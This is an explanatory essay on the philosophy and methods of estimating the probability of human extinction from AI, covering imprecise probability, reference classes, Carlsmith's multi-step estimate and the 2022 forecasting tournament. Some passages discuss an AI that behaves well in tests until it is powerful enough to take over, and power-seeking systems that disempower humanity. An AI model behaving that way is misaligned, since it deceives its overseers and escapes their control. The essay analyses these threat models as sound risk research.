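Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a reason to doubt that probabilities divide neatly into real ones and mere opinions. Even the odds at roulette depend on which facts the person calculating them chooses to use. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than the standard odds do, and used it successfully in casinos. Höltgen thinks probabilities are useful when they are calibrated over a set of events that matter equally to the person using them. If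 a trader makes equal bets on 100 events, each forecast at 17%, and 17 of them will happen, he can work out his total winnings without knowing which 17.

But this justification doesn't extend easily to extinction, which is a single event and matters more than any other. The number of extinctions this century will be zero or one, so no forecast between those numbers can match it. A figure of 10% could be useful in Höltgen's sense only as one of many forecasts about things of comparable importance.

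### Popper and Miller's theorem

Masrani and Chugg take their distrust of numerical beliefs from Popper, who also tried to prove that probabilities cannot measure how far evidence supports a theory. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), Popper and Miller argued specifically against inductive support, meaning support for the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

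A die roll illustrates the proof. Let the hypothesis h be "the die landed on six" and the evidence e be "the die landed on an even number". Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split h into two claims that together are equivalent to it. One is "h or e", here "six or even", which follows from the evidence. The other is "h or not e", here "six or odd", which they regard as the part that goes beyond the evidence. Learning e raises the probability of the first claim from 1/2 to 1 but lowers that of the second from 2/3 to 1/3.

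The second claim can never become more probable, whatever the hypothesis and the evidence. The total change in the probability of h is

P(h | e) − P(h) = [1 − P(h or e)] − [1 − P(e)][1 − P(h | e)]

For the die this is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Neither term in the formula can be negative before the subtraction, so all of the increase comes from the claim that the evidence already implies. Popper and Miller concluded that probabilistic support is purely deductive. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which they called the result "completely devastating" to the inductive view of probability.

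The algebra is correct, but most philosophers reject the way Popper and Miller divide up the hypothesis. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that many consequences of a hypothesis follow only from the two claims together. One example is "it landed on six", which goes beyond the evidence that "it landed on an even number", yet that evidence doubled its probability. In any case, the theorem is about what evidence can support, and it doesn't rule out being 10% confident of something.

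An older argument of Popper's is more troubling for AI forecasts. If two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the evidence can't change the ratio of their probabilities. In an example from Martin and colleagues, no number of white swans seen in Raleigh will favour "all swans are white" over "all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white". *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes that induction by probability cannot work at all.

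That seems too strong, because we can look at swans somewhere else. But suppose one hypothesis is that an AI is safe, and the other is that it will behave well only until it is powerful enough to take over. Both imply good behaviour in today's tests. Someone who thinks the first hypothesis is three times as likely as the second will still think so after the AI has passed a million tests. Until researchers have evidence that can distinguish the two, each person's answer depends heavily on their initial estimate, which may be one reason well-informed people give such different figures for extinction.

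### Small worlds and large ones

A better case for withholding numbers comes partly from Leonard Savage, whose theory is one of the foundations of decision-making with single probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes a man finishing an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth egg may be rotten. The man can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away, and he can list what will happen in each case if the egg is good and if it is bad. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. He thought it would be ridiculous to plan a whole life this way, by listing every possible state of the world and every policy in advance.

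The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* makes a similar point using poker. A player who knows the rules and the deck can usefully calculate the odds on an opponent's hand. Someone who has never heard of a card game could also assign probabilities to whatever she imagines is going on, but she would do better to ask for the rules. On this view, people who put numbers on the distant future assume that they are like the first player and already know the rules.

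Economists had drawn a related distinction earlier. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, where we have grounds for definite odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and when a new invention would become obsolete were all uncertain in a sense that roulette was not. He saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things.

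The war began two years later. Keynes may well have been right that nobody in 1937 could calculate its probability, but anyone who thought it no more likely than a war between Canada and the United States would have been badly mistaken. Some estimates can be much better than others even when no exact figure has a scientific basis.

### A range of probabilities

One could ask Masrani whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing the only black ball from an urn of 100 balls. If he thinks it less likely, he puts it below 1%, whatever he calls that judgment. Urns of other sizes would narrow the answer. At some point he might say that he considers neither event more likely, and doesn't consider them equally likely either. That is a reasonable reply from someone with little evidence, but it still gives him upper and lower limits, and so a range.

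A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why someone might want to express ignorance as a range. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) describes a version with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Yet the same people would rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

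No single set of credences fits both choices. The first suggests that people give black a probability below 1/3. The second suggests that they give "red or yellow" a probability below 2/3, which puts black above 1/3. Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational. Others say that they don't have a single credence in black. The evidence fixes the probability of red at 1/3 but allows anything from 0 to 2/3 for black, and people prefer to bet where they know the odds.

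Theories of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function obeys the ordinary rules, so its probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 1, but the probability of extinction may be 1% in one function and 50% in another. A person who keeps the whole set thinks her evidence doesn't single out any of these numbers, which differs from being unsure which one is correct.

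A person who uses a range can pass up a certain gain, the reverse of a Dutch book, in which a person accepts bets that guarantee a loss. Adam Elga imagines two bets offered one after the other. The first wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. On average, the first makes money if the probability of the claim is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so a person with a single probability always has a reason to take at least one. A person whose range runs from 10% to 80% may turn down both, because each loses money on average at some probabilities in her range. Defenders of ranges can answer that she should consider the two bets together if she knows that both are coming.

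Nobody has a good rule for how wide a range should be, either. The philosopher Roger White discussed the idea that it should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, found a counterexample in which someone draws a coin at random from a bag where every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. The drawn coin's chance of heads could be almost anything, but 50% is clearly the right credence. So even great ignorance can justify an exact number if the ignorance is symmetrical, as it was with Alexander's second coin.

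### Causes nobody has thought of

Some of the width of the range for extinction comes from causes that nobody has described. Humanity either goes extinct or doesn't, but the probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it might happen, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers call these unknown ways the catch-all hypothesis. A forecaster can give it a probability, say 5%, but it is difficult to revise that probability in the light of evidence.

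To do so she needs to know how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose that AI systems behave well for ten years, and that she would have given this an 80% chance if no unknown cause was going to kill us. She also needs to know how likely it was if an unknown cause was going to kill us, but that depends on what the cause is, which by definition she can't say. If she chooses 10%, her credence in the catch-all falls from 5% to 0.7%, and if she chooses 90%, it rises to 5.6%. She has no basis for choosing between them, so even an exact starting figure becomes a range.

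The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that someone who thinks of a new possibility should reduce the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, keeping the ratios between them the same. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction 10% and survival 90%, with no catch-all, and then thinks of a new way for AI to kill everyone, to which she gives 5%. The old figures shrink to 9.5% and 85.5%, and the total for extinction rises to 14.5%. If she had instead thought of a new way to survive, also at 5%, extinction would have fallen to 9.5%. She could not have known beforehand which kind of possibility she would think of.

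The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones, which Karni and Vierø's rule keeps fixed. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. He had never considered this, and it makes him think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

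*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) deals with limited awareness by separating which statements a person understands from how likely she thinks they are, a distinction ordinary theories don't make. Someone in 1900 had no credence, not even a low one, that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, because she wouldn't have understood the statement. But she did understand "everyone will be dead by 2100" and could have had a credence in it. Unawareness therefore makes the estimate unreliable, but not impossible.

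### When a range is too wide to use

Wide ranges matter most when people try to compare the long-run effects of their actions. Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of uncertainty about these effects from a serious one. In the harmless form, someone considers helping an old lady across the road. The delay may affect who meets whom, and so who is born, and perhaps lead to a murderous dictator in the next century. But not helping her is just as likely to do so, so the person can ignore both possibilities.

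The serious form of cluelessness arises when there are real but conflicting reasons. Mosquito nets save children from malaria, but they may also change the size of the population, with effects that could be good or bad and could outweigh the lives saved. The arguments differ in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and explores the idea that a rational person facing it would have imprecise credences. She allows that the right response may instead be to settle on a credence and act on it.

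Mogensen takes the idea further by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, and the malaria charity can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The malaria charity looks clearly better on these figures, but they leave out the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change in risk of one part in ten thousand trillion is worth one life. Nobody can say whether giving out malaria nets raises or lowers the risk of extinction by such a tiny amount. A wide enough set of probabilities will therefore include some that favour Make-A-Wish. A person who prefers one option only when every probability in her set favours it will then have no preference between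 the two charities.

Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set must be this wide and that his argument rests largely on intuition. It also depends on giving enormous weight to people who might live in the distant future. Someone who cared only about people alive today could easily choose the nets.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness, our inability to conceive of many of the futures that matter, makes the problem worse, even for people trying to prevent extinction. The futures we do think of aren't a fair sample, he says, since we may notice the possibilities that happen to interest us. He concludes that if the aim is to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, we have no justification for preferring any action, including work on AI safety, to any other.

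DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that not knowing whether unforeseeable effects will be good or bad is no reason to assume they cancel out exactly. He also considers an objection, which he attributes to Richard Ngo, that we are unaware of many things in everyday decisions too, yet we are not clueless about those decisions. He answers that we become clueless only when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in what we don't know. In everyday decisions, we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success.

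By that test, how much a range matters depends on the decision. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is between 1% and 50% can't set an insurance premium, but if she would support a safety measure at any risk above 0.1%, the width of the range doesn't affect her decision. DiGiovanni's doubt is whether the measure would reduce the risk at all, and a more exact figure for the risk wouldn't settle that.

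## How extinction estimates are built, and where each method is weak

A credence, whether a single number or a range, is only as good as the evidence behind it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can offer a sceptic three kinds of support for a probability: a record of similar past cases, a model of how the event comes about, or her own judgment. They think none of these justifies a figure for human extinction from AI.

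They argue that existing forecasts are unreliable and lack justification, an argument they call "empirical". Unlike Deutsch, they don't claim that the probability is unknowable, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They think the forecasts could improve in theory, but don't expect this to happen soon. They don't mind people making such forecasts for academic or private purposes, but they object to governments relying on them, partly because a government owes the public an explanation.

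### Past cases

No two events are exactly alike, so Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases can be more or less useful for estimating a probability. A coin toss closely resembles earlier tosses. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened.

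Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for comparable cases anyway, to give people starting points they could adjust. His estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his figures for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
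| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance that such an invention kills everyone | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
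| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The average also depends heavily on how a class is defined. About half of all species of megafauna (mammoths and other very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so if humans are the only species in the class, the extinction rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven drove nothing to extinction, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. For all 450 or so primates, the same extinctions give an average of 0.11%.

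The estimate based on earlier inventions has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how many past scares the analyst decides to count. No invention has killed everyone, so the estimate relies on a formula for events that have never happened. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that puts the chance of a disaster next time at (s + ½)/(n + 1) after s disasters in n cases. If seven earlier inventions looked threatening, the chance is 0.5/8, or about 6%, and if 80 did, it is 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

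People who agreed on the classes and their weights would also have to agree on how to average the figures. The ordinary average of his fifty-year figures is about 4%. The geometric average, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, is about 0.03%, because a few tiny numbers lower it sharply.

Freitas-Groff addresses the complaint that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the class that suits its view. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That seems right. Most of his classes don't support a probability of doom above one half, so someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not probably needs an argument that doesn't come from past cases.

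Narayanan and Kapoor object that such classes provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Writers on AI risk most often use the comparison with a new species, but even they have doubts about it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People will also design the AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

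### Why asteroids are easier

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and is unsure only which bust holds it.

Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe either, but scientists can estimate how often to expect one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and larger ones are rarer in a regular way. For example, if impacts of some modest energy happened once a year, and impacts became eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy, then an impact a million times as powerful would be six steps up and happen about once in 8⁶, or 262,000, years. Scientists use data from nuclear tests and some physics to calculate how powerful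 an impact must be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that threshold.

Extending a trend in this way is much less reliable when the trend depends on people. The blogger titotal tries it with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers had recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a power law: each time the death toll rises tenfold, attacks become rarer by a fixed factor. Extending the pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

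titotal advises against taking that number very seriously. The pattern holds over about three tenfold steps, and the extrapolation needs seven more. The exponent, which sets how quickly large attacks become rarer, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven tenfold steps, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

Researchers can estimate the risk from terrorism using a long record of attacks, and the risk from asteroids using physics, but they have no comparable record or physics for AI. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present systems rather than the future ones that people fear. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from AI incidents and called the fit "tenuous". Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be before people could no longer stop it.

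Some researchers have modelled when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far less certain than those behind the asteroid estimate. The assumption also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

### Multiplying the steps

Without a tested theory, a forecaster can still break the event into steps and guess how likely each one is. Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the probability that AI systems which seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his six steps assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

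1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
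5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. This is the probability of an existential catastrophe, not of extinction. If such a takeover had an even chance of killing everyone, the probability of extinction would be about 2.6%.

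Small changes in the inputs have a large combined effect. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising every step by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. Ten points is a modest error for guesses of this kind. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave about 1% and 40%, and he found that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he revised.

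The steps do help people find out where they disagree. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% chance that such systems will be possible by 2070 with 100% raises the result only to 7.9%, so someone who gets 50% must disagree with him about something else as well, probably about how hard it is to build safe systems or to stop unsafe ones.

Critics often say that long chains make the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith accepts that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will give a chain of ten near-certain steps only a 35% chance, and a chain of twenty only 12%. When estimating later steps, people may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones have happened, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are.

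titotal thinks Nate Silver made the second mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. But a candidate who gets through the early stages has shown strengths that will help him later. If surviving the first three had raised Trump's chance at each of the others to 80%, the total would have been 6.4%. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to control them, they are probably harder to stop than we would have guessed beforehand. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step is supposed to allow for this, but it is hard to know whether it allows enough.

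Using fewer steps can lead to the opposite error, because it hides how many things have to happen. titotal notes that long campaigns did stop earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain. As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three steps and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in six. His chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as power-seeking by less sophisticated systems, so he calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

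### When averages mislead

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by a health economist who writes as Froolow, applies a similar chain to the opinions of 42 people interested in AI risk. The respondents assumed that AGI would be invented and gave a probability for each later step toward a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of such a catastrophe.

Froolow then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

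The results cluster at the low end because a high answer to one step can't make up for a low answer to another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. The more the answers to each step differ, especially when they span orders of magnitude, the more often a single low answer determines the result.

Froolow concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk. The first claim may follow from the survey, but the second doesn't. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 0.1% and in one where it is 40%. The geometric average is 2%, but the probability of catastrophe is half of 0.1% plus half of 40%, or about 20%. Anyone who has to state a single probability should say 20%. The survey's average of 18.7% is misleading only if people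 take it as the most likely level of risk, because most of that average comes from a minority of very dangerous worlds.

This is a good reason to find out whether we are in a low-risk or a high-risk world. Froolow thinks the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, because the answers to it differed greatly between the low-risk and high-risk results.

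The simulation also treats disagreement between people as a set of possible worlds, and it combines one person's answer to one step with another person's answer to the next. If the same facts make several steps likely or unlikely together, extreme results should be more common than they are in the simulation. Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

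All of these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much that assumption can matter when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

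Allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted.

The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York shows how the chance of an error in a calculation can exceed the risk being calculated. Physicists had put the chance that the collider would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. The physicists had in fact made a mistake by reasoning partly from the Earth's survival, since any observers would be on a surviving planet even if such disasters were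 common. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so it still supported the physicists' conclusion.

Some errors can't be found by checking the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred because he left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. Deutsch has this kind of ignorance in mind.

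The formula most undermines the view that AI is certainly harmless. Someone with an argument that AI can't cause extinction might allow a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of extinction if it is. She should then put the total risk at 0.5% rather than zero.

Ord and colleagues expect the correction for possible error to be negligible when a risk is already near 10%, but their example assumes that a serious flaw is unlikely. Arguments about AI are much less secure than a physicist's calculation. If Carlsmith's argument has an even chance of being badly flawed, and the true risk in that case could be anything from 0.1% to 50%, his 5% estimate becomes anything from 2.6% to 27.5%. Allowing for error could therefore raise or lower his estimate, whereas it nearly always raises a tiny one, which can't fall much further.

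Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. A forecaster who allows for such errors, as Bostrom recommends, must therefore end with a guess, however good the model is. Ord and colleagues agree that these quantities are very hard to estimate, but think independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Forecasts of AI risk mostly rely on the same few arguments, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence.

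### Judgment

Without past cases or models to rely on, estimates rest on judgment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found hardly any quantitative models. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think a forecaster's hunches about it are worth more than anyone else's.

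Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is not enough reason to trust her estimate of extinction risk. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, they say, we would not start preparing for them. They add that scoring rules can hardly detect a forecaster who overstates very small risks. They also suspect that estimates are too high because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but don't examine them because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

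Modesty can also raise an estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

The wording of the question may matter even more. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of several hundred, and most likely far more. A careless survey of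 untrained people is therefore almost no use for estimating the size of the risk.

Better methods of collecting judgments exist, but *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) found that no published estimate of the risk of human extinction had used a rigorous method suited to the task. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on various threats and found that every one that dealt with AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. It also rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness and ease of use, and every method did badly on at least one criterion.

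Using more mathematics did not always produce better estimates. Two papers on the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because of different interpretations of the same kind of historical data.

For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend more structured ways of combining expert opinions, such as the Delphi technique. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their answers. This can expose a bad argument or a misread question, but it adds no evidence beyond what the experts already have.

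Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to Beard and colleagues in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noted that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, so there are "no shortcuts". He also objected that Beard and colleagues had tried to study the probability of a catastrophe separately from its severity. A nuclear war is an existential catastrophe only if its effects are bad enough, so estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war requires estimating how severe the war would be as well as how likely it is.

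Finally, Baum argued that risk analysts often don't need a number. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are also often more interested in the analysis than in the final figure. Beard and colleagues broadly agreed in their rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but thought researchers could still make some easy improvements in how they choose and apply methods.

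### What explicit numbers can still do

Some forecasters defend explicit numbers even where the evidence is poor, partly because numbers make it possible to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone estimates the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone implies a chance of extinction of 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

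Numbers also let people track how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Meanwhile, newspapers were publishing confident articles, some predicting an invasion and others predicting none. Defenders of forecasting argue that AI risk can be treated similarly. They say that people can state now how much a given event would change their estimate, and that those who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress will lose credibility.

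Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of political events, which have rough precedents and which forecasters can learn to predict. They also welcome forecasts of AI progress, because a forecaster's success in predicting earlier milestones is a reason to trust her about later ones. Their essay suggests they would deny that this skill carries over to extinction. They also think hardly any evidence could change people's minds about extinction, so forecasts of it mostly reflect people's initial beliefs.

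Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers improve communication. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

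This is a fair description of how people often use p(doom), but it isn't an objection to checking a person's beliefs for consistency. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their forecast needs less precision than a percentage because it gives only the direction of a change. But it depends on the same unknowns, including how hard AI will be to control and what people will learn in the extra time.

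## What forecasting records and tournaments show

Nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction, so the next best approach is to ask people who have forecast other things well. The obvious candidates are superforecasters, though they mostly earned that name on questions that resolved within a year or two. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Later that year, Karger, Tetlock and others ran a tournament meant to get around these problems.

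### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, argued, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for tasks other than predicting extinction, such as persuading other participants, forecasting smaller disasters, and guessing what other people would say.

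For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the median forecasts of the experts and of the superforecasters. The organisers could check those predictions straight away and reward the most accurate. The reasoning is that if everyone else is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their forecasts is to try to find it too.

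Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, in a test on Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Both conditions are doubtful for extinction forecasts, because effort doesn't help much when there is little evidence to find, and anyone who enters a second tournament can look up the medians from the first.

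The median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. But a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates below the superforecasters' median, and a quarter of the superforecasters said at least 1%. The question counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

Experts and superforecasters were proportionally closer together on smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people, and teams with low estimates emphasized this. They noted that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand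 in tribes without outside contact, and asked why an AI would bother to hunt them down. This is a good argument against extinction by war or disease, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to consume the resources that even remote people need to live.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. (Only some participants replied, including about two dozen AI experts, so the starting figures differ from those above.)

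Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about existential risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about existential risk.

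### Why months of argument changed so little

Hardly anyone changed their mind, although the organisers paid people to be persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was less risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

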